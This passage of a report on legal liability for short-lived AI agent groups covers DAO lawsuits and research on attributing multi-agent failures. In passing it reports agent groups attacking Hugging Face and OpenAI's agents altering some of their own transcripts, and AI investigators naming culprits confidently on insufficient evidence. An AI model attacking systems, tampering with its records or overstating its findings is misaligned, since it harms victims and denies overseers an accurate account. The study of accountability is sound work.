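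The British orders would closely fit an operator that set up a new limited liability company for each job, rented servers in its name, ran a group of agents for two days and then closed the company. A rule modelled on the building liability order would let the victim claim against the parent company, even after the operating company had dissolved. Lawmakers would have to extend the rule to cover individuals who owned the operating company directly.

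A victim would still have to find the parent. CMS's *The “just and equitable” test for Building Liability Orders* notes that a court decision has made it harder for British claimants to get information about associated companies before they establish that the original company is liable. They can at least look up the company's shareholders and directors in a public register, whereas a victim of AI agents may have no company name to search for.

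The test of control is less helpful when the agents belong to several operators. The operator of a coordinating agent that chose the other agents and assigned their work might have "practical command" of the group, but the other operators usually would not. A developer shapes what a model will and won't do, but this looks more like influence than command if the developer neither chooses the task nor runs the agents. If the agents organised themselves without a coordinator, perhaps nobody had command.

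Lawmakers could use a looser test, similar to the shared-director rule. Two operators could count as associated if they shared an account or a human manager, and a judge could then release those with no meaningful connection to the harm. This would protect honest operators better than automatic liability, but it would take far more court time. The Manchester hearing took six weeks with only eleven respondents, and a court could not examine the circumstances of 1,200 operators in the same way.

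### What could be the "continuing business"

Successor liability would be harder to apply to agent groups, because courts look for a business that somebody took over. The Finnish buyers acquired asphalt operations with customers, and the German groups kept their factories and brands. An agent group that worked for two days may have had no customers, factories or brand, and the next group may have no reason to present itself as the same business. The first group's stored memory could show continuity, but anyone with a copy could use it.

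Once a group of agents has been dissolved, its output may be the only thing left to trace. If agents stole a customer list and a retailer now uses it, a court could treat the retailer as having taken over the benefit of the group's work. A retailer that ordered the theft should pay for all the damage. One that unknowingly bought the list from a broker has a better case for a limit, such as the one in Germany's 2013 law, which capped a successor's fine at the value of the assets it had taken over. If the list was worth $20,000 and the theft caused $2 million of damage, a similar cap would give the victim only 1 per cent of the loss, but without one the retailer would owe 100 times what it had gained.

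Some groups of agents would leave no benefit that a claimant could trace to a later business. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test would score them, which was worth nothing to such a business. For these groups, the operators would have to owe the debt from the time the agents ran, whatever happened to the agents afterwards. An operator can close a group in seconds, whereas the German groups had about two years to reorganise between the fines and the first cancellations.

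A long time limit for suing would also help less with agent groups than it did with buildings in Britain. The walls of Admiralty Quarter were still standing in 2018, nine years after completion, so inspectors could open them and take samples. An agent group leaves only its records and traces on other people's systems, so a 30-year limit would be of little use if the operator could delete the transcripts after 30 days.

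The Ardmore order suggests a way to make operators keep records. A court could decide early that a parent company is liable for any harm its subsidiary's agents are found to have caused, and set the amount later. The parent would then have a reason to preserve any record that might reduce the bill, and the court could assume that any missing records would have counted against the parent.

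## Blockchain collectives that courts treated as partnerships

A British court can make an associated company pay only after someone has identified the original company, usually from a public register. Some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) handle large sums but have never registered anywhere. People run a DAO through programs on a blockchain and votes among token holders, often with no office, directors or legal form. When regulators and investors sued DAOs in the United States, judges first had to decide whether there was anyone to sue. These cases are a close precedent for short-lived agent groups, which also coordinate through software and have no registered form.

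### How a DAO works

A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions. Many computers hold copies of it, so no bank or other central authority has to maintain it. It can also store programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and move it according to rules in their code.

A DAO issues tokens that let their holders vote on how to run these programs. At Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, a token holder who wanted a change usually discussed it on an online forum, took an informal poll and then called a binding vote on the blockchain. Token holders could vote to change the software, suspend trading or spend money from the group's treasury.

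The ledger lists members by wallet address, not by name. Many tokens trade on public exchanges, so someone can buy them, vote and sell them on the same day. People still do much of the work. Lido DAO, which pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards for verifying transactions, allegedly has more than 70 employees.

### Court papers in a chat box

Ooki began as a limited liability company called bZeroX. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) describes how the company's software let customers bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, found that bZeroX had neither registered nor checked who its customers were.

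In August 2021 the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control of the platform to a DAO that was later renamed Ooki. They gave its token holders the administrator keys, which let them change the software and direct the funds it held. The platform kept operating as before and charging fees. Kistner had said on a public call that when regulators asked the group to comply, it could do nothing "because we've given it all to the community".

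When the founders gave up the company, they also gave up its limited liability, so a claim might now reach members' own money. They accepted this higher A in the formula for expected payment because they hoped p would fall to almost nothing.

The CFTC sued Ooki DAO on 22 September 2022 and settled with its founders at the same time. The founders had to pay $250,000, according to Blockworks. A claimant must normally deliver the court papers to the defendant, but Ooki had no address or officers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted them on its forum. Someone on the forum soon acknowledged the lawsuit and discussed what to do next.

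Four cryptocurrency industry organisations objected that Ooki was a technology rather than a group of people, and that suing it was like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick replied that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the administrator keys, and could now sue the group that held them.

Californian law allows claimants to sue an unincorporated association, a group of people who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Orrick found that the CFTC had sufficiently alleged that Ooki was one. He counted everyone who held tokens during the relevant period as a member, even if they never voted, because anyone who did not want a say in running the DAO could have sold the tokens or given them away. He wrote that fairness also required the court to recognise the group, because the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible".

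The CFTC mentioned at a hearing that Bean and Kistner held tokens, so Orrick ordered the agency to serve them personally as well. On 20 December 2022 he ruled that the DAO had received proper notice, but he had not yet decided whether it had broken the law.

### What the judgment achieved

Ooki DAO lost by default, partly because nobody appeared in court for it, according to Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*. In its judgment of 8 June, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to take down its website. The CFTC (2023) stressed that the court had held a DAO to be a "person" under the law on commodity trading. Because no one had argued Ooki's side by then, that conclusion has been tested less than a contested ruling would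 have been.

It is unclear whether anyone paid the penalty. The CFTC may have been able to collect it from the founders, since its 2022 settlement order found them liable, as members, for any debts arising from the DAO's violations.

The order to shut down could take effect without the DAO's cooperation. Any American company that hosted Ooki's website or registered its domain name had to remove the offending pages once it learned of the order. It also had to preserve documents about the site and tell the CFTC about any other websites the DAO ran. These gatekeepers had offices and other customers to protect, and they appear to have complied. A July 2024 proposal to Lido's token holders, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, warned that the order had led to takedowns of Ooki's web services.

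A program on a blockchain stays there when its website is taken down, and people with enough technical skill can usually still reach it directly. But most customers need a website, so losing it can end much of the business.

### The theft from bZx and the liability of every token holder

The CFTC's penalty would have gone to the government, so customers had to bring their own claim to recover their losses, which were far larger than the penalty. On 5 November 2021, when the DAO was still called bZx, a hacker emailed one of its developers a Word document containing malicious software. The software exposed a private key that controlled customers' funds on two of the three blockchains the platform used, and the hacker took about $55 million. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the customers alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years.

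Nineteen of them, who had lost $1.7 million between them, sued for negligence. The company that had built the platform had already dissolved, so they argued that the DAO was a general partnership and that its partners owed the whole loss. In *Christian Sarcuni, et al. v. bZx DAO, et al* (2023), Judge Larry Burns of the US District Court for the Southern District of California let most of the case continue. He found it plausible that the token holders were partners, because they could vote on how to run the business and on whether to pay themselves from the treasury. In California, as in most American states, people can become partners without intending to.

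The defendants called this a radical expansion of partnership law. Burns disagreed, partly because the founders could have registered the DAO as a limited liability company but chose not to.

The ruling came before any trial, when a judge must assume that the claimant's allegations are true. Kistner and two investment firms stayed in the case, although both firms denied ever holding the tokens. Burns dismissed the claim against bZeroX because it no longer existed when the theft took place. He also dismissed the claim against Bean, with permission to refile, because Bean had too little connection with California, and a court's authority over a partnership does not automatically extend to every partner. It is unclear how the case ended.

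On this theory, someone with $50 of tokens could owe $55 million. Victims who held tokens could be liable too. The defendants argued that some of the customers suing them did hold tokens and were therefore partners in the business they blamed. Burns thought the complaint was too ambiguous to settle this, but he accepted that anyone who held tokens at the relevant time would be liable under the customers' theory.

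### Lido and its large investors

The next case produced a narrower theory. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of the billion Lido tokens in spring 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued Lido, arguing that it should have registered the tokens as securities. Chhabria (2024) explained in *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al* that the founders seemed to be beyond the reach of American courts. One lived in Cyprus, another lived in the Cocos Islands in the Indian Ocean, and nobody seemed to know where the third was. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms as partners in the DAO.

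Lido did not respond at first. The judge authorised Samuels to notify it online, and his side posted *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint in Samuels v. Lido DAO* on its forum. The token holders then had 14 days to answer. Silence had not protected Ooki, so they voted to spend up to 200,000 DAI, a cryptocurrency designed to trade at one dollar, on a company, Dolphin, that would appear in court to argue that Lido was not a legal entity. Dolphin told the court that Lido was only autonomous software.

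Chhabria rejected this in November 2024. Lido allegedly made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and hired staff, and these were "the actions of an entity run by people". The investment firms argued that Lido was not a partnership. They did not claim that it was just software, although one of them, Paradigm, had argued much the same about Ooki two years earlier.

Samuels did not claim that every token holder was a partner, only those with enough tokens to take a meaningful part in running the business. Three of the four firms plausibly met this test:

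- Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, and Lido's website described it as contributing research and computer code.
- Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million on tokens and announced that it would take part in governance.
- Dragonfly had spent $25 million, and had then used its votes to help approve the sale of more tokens to itself. Chhabria considered this a closer call.
- Robot Ventures had bought an unknown number of tokens. Samuels did not allege that it had taken part in governance or said that it would, so the judge dismissed the claim against it. Samuels could ask to add it back if he found better evidence.

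These were again rulings on allegations. Chhabria wrote that evidence might later show the partnership to be as narrow as the three founders or as wide as all token holders. The latest news on Law360's case-tracking page, *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* (2023), is a law firm's January 2025 request to help lead the case. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no final decision on who the partners were.

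Taken together, the cases leave two very different answers to who belongs to a DAO:

| Case | Who could count as a member | A small holder who never votes | A large investor who only buys tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ooki | Anyone who held a token in the period | Included | Included |
| bZx | Anyone who held a token | Included | Included |
| Lido | Those able to take a meaningful part in management | Probably excluded | Excluded on the facts alleged |

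The wide test is easy to apply but could ruin people who had no influence. The narrow test is fairer to them, but the claimant must find evidence of what each member did.

### Registering in exchange for protection

A DAO can avoid partnership liability by adopting a recognised legal form (a "wrapper"). Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming had already passed laws limiting liability for DAOs when Burns ruled in March 2023. Wyoming added another form in 2024, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. A DUNA is a legal person separate from its members, who are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. It needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It may run a business but generally can't pay out the profits as dividends.

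Supporters of partnership by default think it gives groups a reason to register. Members who want limited liability have to adopt a form that a court can recognise, or else risk their own money. The CFTC's head of enforcement called the Ooki judgment a "wake-up call" for anyone hoping to use a DAO to escape the law. The pressure may be working, as ForkLog reports that Miles Jennings, the top lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, responded to the Lido ruling with "It's time to DUNA". But one lawyer's advice doesn't show how many groups have registered, and the first state laws predate both partnership rulings.

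Jennings also criticised the ruling, calling it a huge blow to decentralised governance and warning that even posting in a forum could make someone liable for other members' actions. His warning goes further than the ruling, which relied on large purchases as well as public statements about governance. DL News points out that Samuels only had to make an adequate allegation at that stage.

A more persuasive objection is that liability falls on whoever is visible and rich. Lido's founders were out of reach and its other members were mostly anonymous, so Samuels sued investment firms with American addresses. Much of the evidence against them came from their own announcements or Lido's website. The court dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures, about which the public record contained little. An investor could conclude that it is safer to say nothing, or to vote from an anonymous wallet, than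 to supervise a DAO openly. A partner that pays damages can seek contributions from the others only if it can find them.

Registration can also leave victims worse off. Suppose a DAO has a $5 million treasury. If it is unregistered, its victims have a 20 per cent chance of finding and successfully suing a member rich enough to cover all their losses. If it is registered, they have a 90 per cent chance of winning but can collect only from the treasury.

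| Total loss | Expected payment, unregistered | Expected payment, registered |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.9 million |
| $22.5 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| $55 million | $11 million | $4.5 million |

With these figures, registration helps victims when the loss is below $22.5 million and hurts them when it is larger. For a theft as large as the one at bZx, the registered DAO would need about $12.2 million in its treasury or in insurance to match what victims could expect without registration. A lawmaker who offers limited liability could therefore require minimum assets in return, as in Shavell's second remedy.

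Lido now works partly through registered bodies. Lido's *Recap* (2026), an update for token holders, describes foundations that run on grants and publish annual accounts, while all the fees go to the DAO's treasury. A victim could easily name one of these foundations as a defendant, but might find that it held only its latest grant.

### Whether a group of agents could be a partnership

Partnership by default could be useful against agent groups that never registered or signed anything. If several operators' agents ran a business together and shared the income, a court could treat the operators as partners and make any of them pay for the harm.

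A group that never meant to make money would not be a partnership, but it might still be an unincorporated association, like Ooki. California requires such an association to have a lawful purpose, and the organisations that objected in the Ooki case cited rulings that street gangs don't qualify. Orrick distinguished Ooki because running a trading platform is lawful if the operator follows the rules. By that reasoning, agents that came together to steal might not qualify, even if agents that broke the law while doing a legitimate job would. The federal definition, which applies to federal claims, does not require a lawful purpose, so whether a victim can sue the group could depend on the choice of claim.

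Consent is a bigger obstacle because an operator may not know that its agent has joined a group, and the group may have disbanded before the operator finds out. Token holders, by contrast, chose to acquire their tokens and could sell them. A court might infer consent if the operator had told its agent to hire whatever help it needed, but could hardly infer it just because the agent could exchange messages with others. The narrower test from the Lido case would be easier to justify. Under that test, a court could hold liable the operator of an agent that assigned the work and controlled the money, but not the operator of one that answered a single query.

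Lido's failed argument that it was mere software would also be stronger for a group of AI agents. Chhabria rejected it because Lido allegedly made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and hired staff. A group of agents that found one another and divided up the work without human approval may involve no human decisions of this kind. The victim would then have to bring a separate claim against each operator for how it had set up or supervised its own agent.

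DAOs also leave much better evidence than groups of AI agents do. Agents usually coordinate through private messages, and each operator can delete its own copy. A DAO's blockchain timestamps each transfer and each vote cast on it, and no member can later delete the entry. An investigator can list every wallet that held a token on the day of a theft, even if the DAO has since disbanded. The date matters because, as Chhabria noted, a partner may not be liable for what the partnership did before that partner joined. The investigator still has to match the wallets to people, and tokens that customers keep at an exchange may appear under the exchange's wallet.

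Even notifying a short-lived group of AI agents about a lawsuit would be harder. Ooki and Lido both had forums that members were still reading when the lawsuits began. A group that worked for two days may leave no forum, chat box or website where a claimant could post the court papers.

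## Experiments on finding which agent caused a failure

Even if the victims of a short-lived agent group identify the operators, serve the court papers and obtain complete records of what the agents did, somebody still has to decide from those records which agent caused the harm. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well AI models can do this, mostly by giving them the records of group tasks that failed.

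### Scores on the Who&When benchmark

Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, contains failure records from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Experts marked the decisive error in each record. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The responsible agent is the one that took that step.

In one record, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12 and made no mistake. Another compared the lists at step 16 but overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, so the group answered five instead of six at step 19. The decisive error was at step 16, although it became visible only at step 19.

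The benchmark has 58 records from hand-designed systems and 126 from systems that software assembled automatically. When it appeared, the best methods named the responsible agent about half the time and the decisive step about one time in seven, roughly as often as random guessing would have found the step. A comparison in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that later methods have done much better.

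| Method | Hand-designed: right agent | Hand-designed: right step | Automatic: right agent | Automatic: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| One model reads the whole record (2025) | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| GraphTracer (2025) | 69.7% | 28.0% | 67.4% | 44.4% |
| CHIEF (early 2026) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA (October 2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

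The three later methods all use a graph of how one step affected others, which helps to separate the original mistake from its consequences. EMFA is Liao and colleagues' own method. Deng and colleagues take a similar approach and report finding the right agent in 72.3 per cent of all 184 records and the right step in 52.7 per cent. When they simply gave the whole record to the same model, GLM-5.2, it found the right step only 17.9 per cent of the time, so using a newer model does not by itself explain the result. These tests did not use the strongest models available by late 2026, which may do better.

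An accuracy of 72.3 per cent in identifying the responsible agent may not be good enough for a court. A civil claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not, but an average score does not show how strong the evidence is in any one case. In 1,000 similar disputes, the method would identify the wrong agent 277 times. In about a fifth of all cases, it would identify the right agent but the wrong act, which matters if the claimant has to prove that the operator was careless about a specific act.

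The records are also small. The longest in the hand-designed set has 130 steps, whereas the OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The tests also concern failed tasks, where an investigator can look for the mistake that caused the failure. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did much of what they set out to do, so an investigator would have to look instead for the act that, if left out, would have prevented the harm.

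### Why planted errors give flattering scores

Experts have to study each natural failure to label it, so researchers also create failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the source of the failure is known. On 300 of the text records, Deng and colleagues identified the right step 80.3 per cent of the time. Where those records involved several agents, they identified the right agent 85.4 per cent of the time.

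Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, explain why such scores may mislead. They trained a simple program to pick out the faulty step by the words in each step, without comparing steps. In one of the benchmark's agent systems it was right in all 311 runs, relying heavily on common words such as "already" and "now". GPT-4.1, which could read the whole run, was right in 58.8 per cent. The planted errors had a recognisable style, so the program could find them without analysing what had gone wrong.

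In the same system, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added more reasoning after the error. An operator who used such a tool to investigate real harm could accuse whichever agent wrote last.

On another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural failures, a similar word-based program found 65.7 per cent of the planted errors but only 20 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of the planted errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones. The natural failures came mostly from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap, but scores on natural failures are still the better guide to real disputes, where the errors were not planted for a test.

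### One culprit or several

Researchers also disagree about which agent to blame when one makes a mistake and another fails to catch it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a fact-checking agent that misses a fact invented by another agent, because the group could still have recovered until then. Under the Who&When definition, the agent that invented the fact would be to blame. If a benchmark accepts only one answer, researchers have to choose between the two agents, although a court could hold both operators liable.

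*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines the handover of information between agents to determine whether the receiving agent introduced a mistake, passed one on or repaired it. In the paper's example, a program correctly reported that Braintree and Honolulu were the two birthplaces of American presidents farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and others repeated the mistake. Distinguishing the agent that introduced a mistake from those that repeated it would help an operator whose agent had only relayed what it received. *CoLFA* (2026) adds a safeguard: it judges each step on the information available to the agent at that point, which resembles negligence law.

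Human experts also disagree. In Chen and colleagues' study, independent experts agreed substantially but far from perfectly on which agent was responsible, and less well on which step caused the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows for several plausible explanations of one failure.

Identifying every agent at fault is harder than identifying one. Xu and Gao gave GPT-4.1 conversations in which more than one agent could be at fault, and it named exactly the right set in only 20.7 per cent of them. On a looser measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, it scored 50 per cent, but a rule that blamed every agent scored 49.2 per cent. A court that relied on the looser measure might therefore overestimate how well a tool can tell guilty agents from innocent ones.

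### Which records an investigator needs

To measure the value of complete records, Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with everything each agent had received and produced, then removed parts of the record.

| What the investigating model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
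| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter because an agent's output can look wrong when the agent was following a bad instruction. Chen and colleagues reviewed the Who&When records, which contain only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the failures to an agent. Some low scores on that benchmark may therefore reflect missing evidence as much as poor analysis.

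*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026), a more controlled experiment, shows which details matter most. Its workflows required an agent to update a particular record, such as a customer's order. In the faulty runs, one component picked up a reference to the wrong record, and a later component used that reference to update it. Nothing looked wrong until a final check exposed the mismatch.

With complete records, five AI models found the origin of the error between 33.8 and 97.2 per cent of the time. Zhu and Pu then cut the records down to basic fields that OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, two common logging standards, can carry. The models still detected almost every failure, but found its origin at most 0.5 per cent of the time. Operators can log more than this, but one that doesn't could know that its agents had done something wrong and have almost no chance of learning which agent started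 it.

No model ever found the origin of the failure without the content of each decision, in this case which order the component had chosen. Removing the information that linked each reference to an actual order lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points. Evidence from the end of the chain, such as the altered order and the failed check, was useless by itself. A victim usually has only that kind of evidence, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI searched its own records.

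Redaction is therefore a serious problem, even when an operator has good reasons to black out customers' data or trade secrets. In these experiments, a record with its content blacked out was nearly as useless as no record. On 218 natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection, the models found the decisive step in 9.6 to 24.3 per cent of complete records and in none of the redacted ones.

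Zhu and Pu also tested models on pairs of runs that had different culprits but identical visible records, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When the records were detailed but still ambiguous, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single culprit every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5 per cent. Telling the models to rule out other explanations before answering reduced GPT-5.5's rate to 38.9 per cent and Claude Opus 5's to zero, but did not change the behaviour of the other two. A detailed and confident accusation from an AI investigator is therefore weak evidence unless someone has tested how often that investigator names a culprit when the evidence is insufficient.

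### Running the events again

An investigator with a working copy of the group can change one agent's action and rerun the group to see whether the harm still occurs. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, this raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. The gain was half as large when the investigating model did not know the right answer to the original task. Most methods, including EMFA, skip the rerun and ask a model to predict what would have happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a rerun is necessary.

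One rerun rarely shows which agent caused a failure, because an AI model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose an investigator restarts a group 100 times and the harm occurs 60 times. With agent B's message removed, it occurs 10 times in 100. The message seems to have raised the risk from 10 to 60 per cent, so about five in six of the harmful runs would probably have ended safely without it. This is better evidence than a court could get about two hunters who fired at once, since nobody can rerun the shooting. But the method depends on restarting the same agents in the same surroundings.

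### A simulation with tracing built in

Systems designed for tracing from the start produce far better results. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a framework that records agents' interactions in a signed log, monitors the group's behaviour for changes, and estimates which agents influenced which others. It then corrects the agents it rates as most responsible, for example by changing their rewards or instructions.

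Alqithami tested the framework in 87,480 simulated runs of two tasks. The groups had up to 100 agents, or 500 in an additional test, and up to a tenth of the agents were hostile. The framework detected a violation after a median of 71 steps, and half of the delays were between 39 and 177 steps. When a tenth of the agents were hostile, its top suspect was the right agent 97 per cent of the time. At one step every ten seconds, 71 steps would take about 12 minutes, soon enough to act against a group that lasts two days.

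Finding the responsible agent is harder in a real dispute than in the simulation. The simulation's designers defined violations in advance and knew which agents were hostile, so they could check every accusation. All the agents reported to the same log, whereas agents that meet on the open internet may have no shared log. Hostile agents could know the detection thresholds and try to stay just below them, but the designers assumed they could not forge signatures. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, altered some of their own transcripts.

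The framework also estimates influence by testing whether one agent's past behaviour helps to predict another's. This test can show influence where there is none, for example when two agents react to the same news.

Accurate blame did not stop most of the bad behaviour either. Compared with ordinary training, the framework reduced the share of compromised interactions in 96 per cent of the simulated settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9 per cent. Alqithami also proves that if correcting agents costs more, on average, than an adversary gains, the share of compromised interactions will stay below 100 per cent, but that guarantee would still allow a share of 99 per cent.

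### Dividing blame when several agents contributed

Even a perfect record may show that no single agent caused the harm. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study, describes cases in which one agent's behaviour set off harmful behaviour in the next. A rule that blames only the earliest error would put all the blame on the agent that began the exchange, even if its contribution was small.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases, called the degree of responsibility:

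degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's act decisive. If the harm would not have happened without the act, k is 0 and the agent scores 1. An agent whose act would not be decisive under any combination of changes scores 0.

Suppose a bank releases a payment when two of three agents approve it, and all three approve a fraudulent payment of $900,000. Agent A's approval was not decisive, because B and C would have been enough, but it would have been decisive if B had refused. That is one change, so k is 1 and A scores 1/2. B and C also score 1/2, so the three scores add up to 1.5. If each operator paid half of the $900,000 loss, the victim would receive $1.35 million.

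The measure compares how much each act mattered and was not designed to divide a bill. A court could scale the scores down until they added up to 1, which would give each operator a third here. But the Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperation, is a better-founded method, and its shares always add up to the whole loss. It considers every order in which the agents could join one at a time and counts how often each one's arrival makes the harm possible. Three agents can join in six orders. The second to arrive always completes the pair of approvals, and each agent is second in two of the six orders. Each one's share is therefore 2/6, or a third, and each operator pays $300,000.

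The two methods give different results when the agents' roles differ. Suppose A steals a password that either B or C could use to take the money, and all three act. A was indispensable and scores 1 for responsibility, while B and C score 1/2 each because either could have replaced the other.

| Agent | Degree of responsibility | Payment if scaled to add up to the loss | Shapley share | Payment under Shapley |
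|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stole the password) | 1 | $450,000 | 2/3 | $600,000 |
| B (could use it) | 1/2 | $225,000 | 1/6 | $150,000 |
| C (could use it) | 1/2 | $225,000 | 1/6 | $150,000 |

Neither division is simply correct, so lawmakers who wanted a formula would have to choose one, and also decide whether to count agents or operators. If A and B in the bank example belonged to one operator, that operator could have released the payment without C. C's operator would pay a third of the loss if the formula counted agents, but nothing if it counted operators, because its approval would never have made a difference. Someone who hid that they ran both A and B could therefore shift $300,000 of the loss to C's operator.

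The Shapley value also does not depend on fault. An agent that innocently supplied a map essential to a robbery would receive as large a share as the agent that used the map to commit it. A court would first have to decide which operators were liable, and could then use the formula to work out what they owed one another. If the operators are jointly and severally liable, the victim need not wait for that calculation.

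The calculation also becomes unmanageable for large groups, because it requires knowing whether the harm would have happened with each possible combination of agents. Three agents form 8 combinations, 20 form more than a million, and the 700 that attacked Hugging Face form too many to list. Alqithami's framework uses a Shapley-style formula with only a sample of combinations for each event. In a real case, testing even a sample would mean running parts of the group again.

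### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Could there be groups for which no division of responsibility is acceptable? Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out to prove that there are. They study groups of people and AI agents, and require any fair division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

- Only a member that helped to cause the outcome can bear a share.
- A member's share cannot exceed the probability with which it could have foreseen the outcome.
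- At least one member must bear more than a trivial share.
- The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies when people and agents form a feedback loop, in which each reacts to the others. It assumes that the loop settles into a single stable pattern, and that an agent can foresee an outcome, even partly, only if it affects that outcome. It also assumes that each AI agent acts partly as its human supervisor would wish and partly on private information.

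Each AI agent gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1. This is the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by the share of its beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs do not reveal. Let a be the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops, and n the number of members in the smallest loop. The proof then has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on how members of the loop react to one another. Nobody outside the loop affects those outcomes, so only the n members can bear a share.
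2. To foresee such an outcome, a member would have to predict an AI agent that acts partly on private information. Its chance of foreseeing the outcome is therefore at most 1 − a.
3. No share can exceed what the member could foresee, so all the shares together come to at most n × (1 − a).
4. The shares must add up to 1, which is impossible if n × (1 − a) is less than 1, or in other words if a is greater than 1 − 1/n.

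In a loop of one person and two agents, the limit is about 0.67. If a is 0.7, each of the three members can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, or 0.9 in total, so a tenth belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the model on 3,000 artificial groups. The results matched the theorem, but this confirms only that the model is internally consistent. Nobody has yet measured these autonomy scores in working systems.

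The second step is the weakest, because people can often foresee an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. If a group of trading agents lost money on 95 days out of 100, its operator could be 95 per cent sure of a loss tomorrow without predicting a single trade. One bound in the paper's appendix includes a term for how likely the outcome was anyway, but the final limit of 1 − a omits it. The theorem is therefore more convincing for rare and surprising harms than for ones that anybody could expect.

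The theorem also covers fewer groups than its name suggests, because it requires a loop that includes a person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were reacting to one another while OpenAI did not know what they were doing, so the theorem would not apply to their exchanges. People can also escape much of the responsibility even below the limit. In a loop of one person and two agents with an autonomy score of 0.5, the shares can add up to 1, but the person can bear at most half, and the rest would fall on agents that own nothing.

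The theorem does not rule out laws that make operators liable without fault. Such laws do not meet its second condition, because strict liability does not depend on what an operator could have foreseen. With three operators, a score of 0.7 and a loss of $1 million, the theorem's conditions would leave at least $100,000 unassigned. Under strict joint and several liability, the victim could claim the full $1 million from any operator whose agent had contributed.

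Ordinary negligence law does not meet the second condition either. A careless driver who could foresee a 1 per cent chance of a crash pays for all the damage if it happens, not 1 per cent of it. The *Barker* ruling on asbestos came closer, because it divided damages according to risk, but Parliament soon overrode it for mesothelioma. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability as a precedent for sharing responsibility above the limit. Their argument is a reason not to divide damages according to what each operator could foresee. Even under a strict rule, a victim would have to show which operators' agents had contributed.

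### What disappears with the group

That proof depends on evidence which may vanish within hours of the group itself.

| What disappears | What it could have shown | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of inputs, decisions and messages | Who introduced the harmful step and who only passed it on | The operator deletes them or never recorded them |
| Each agent's stored memory | Where an agent got a fact, a password or an instruction | It is wiped when the agent stops |
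| The exact version of the AI model | Whether the same agent would do the same thing again | The developer updates or retires the model |
| The other agents and the surrounding systems | Whether the harm would have happened without one agent | The agents stop, and websites and databases change |

Operators can save logs and memory cheaply, and the experiments suggest that these are the most useful evidence. In Chen and colleagues' study, complete records helped far more than the ability to rerun the group. An operator that can keep only some of the evidence should keep what each agent received and what it decided.

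Operators often don't control the model version, and a rerun on a newer version would test a different agent. An operator that downloaded an open-weight model can keep a copy indefinitely, but if the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer would have to preserve the old version or agree to run it for the investigator.

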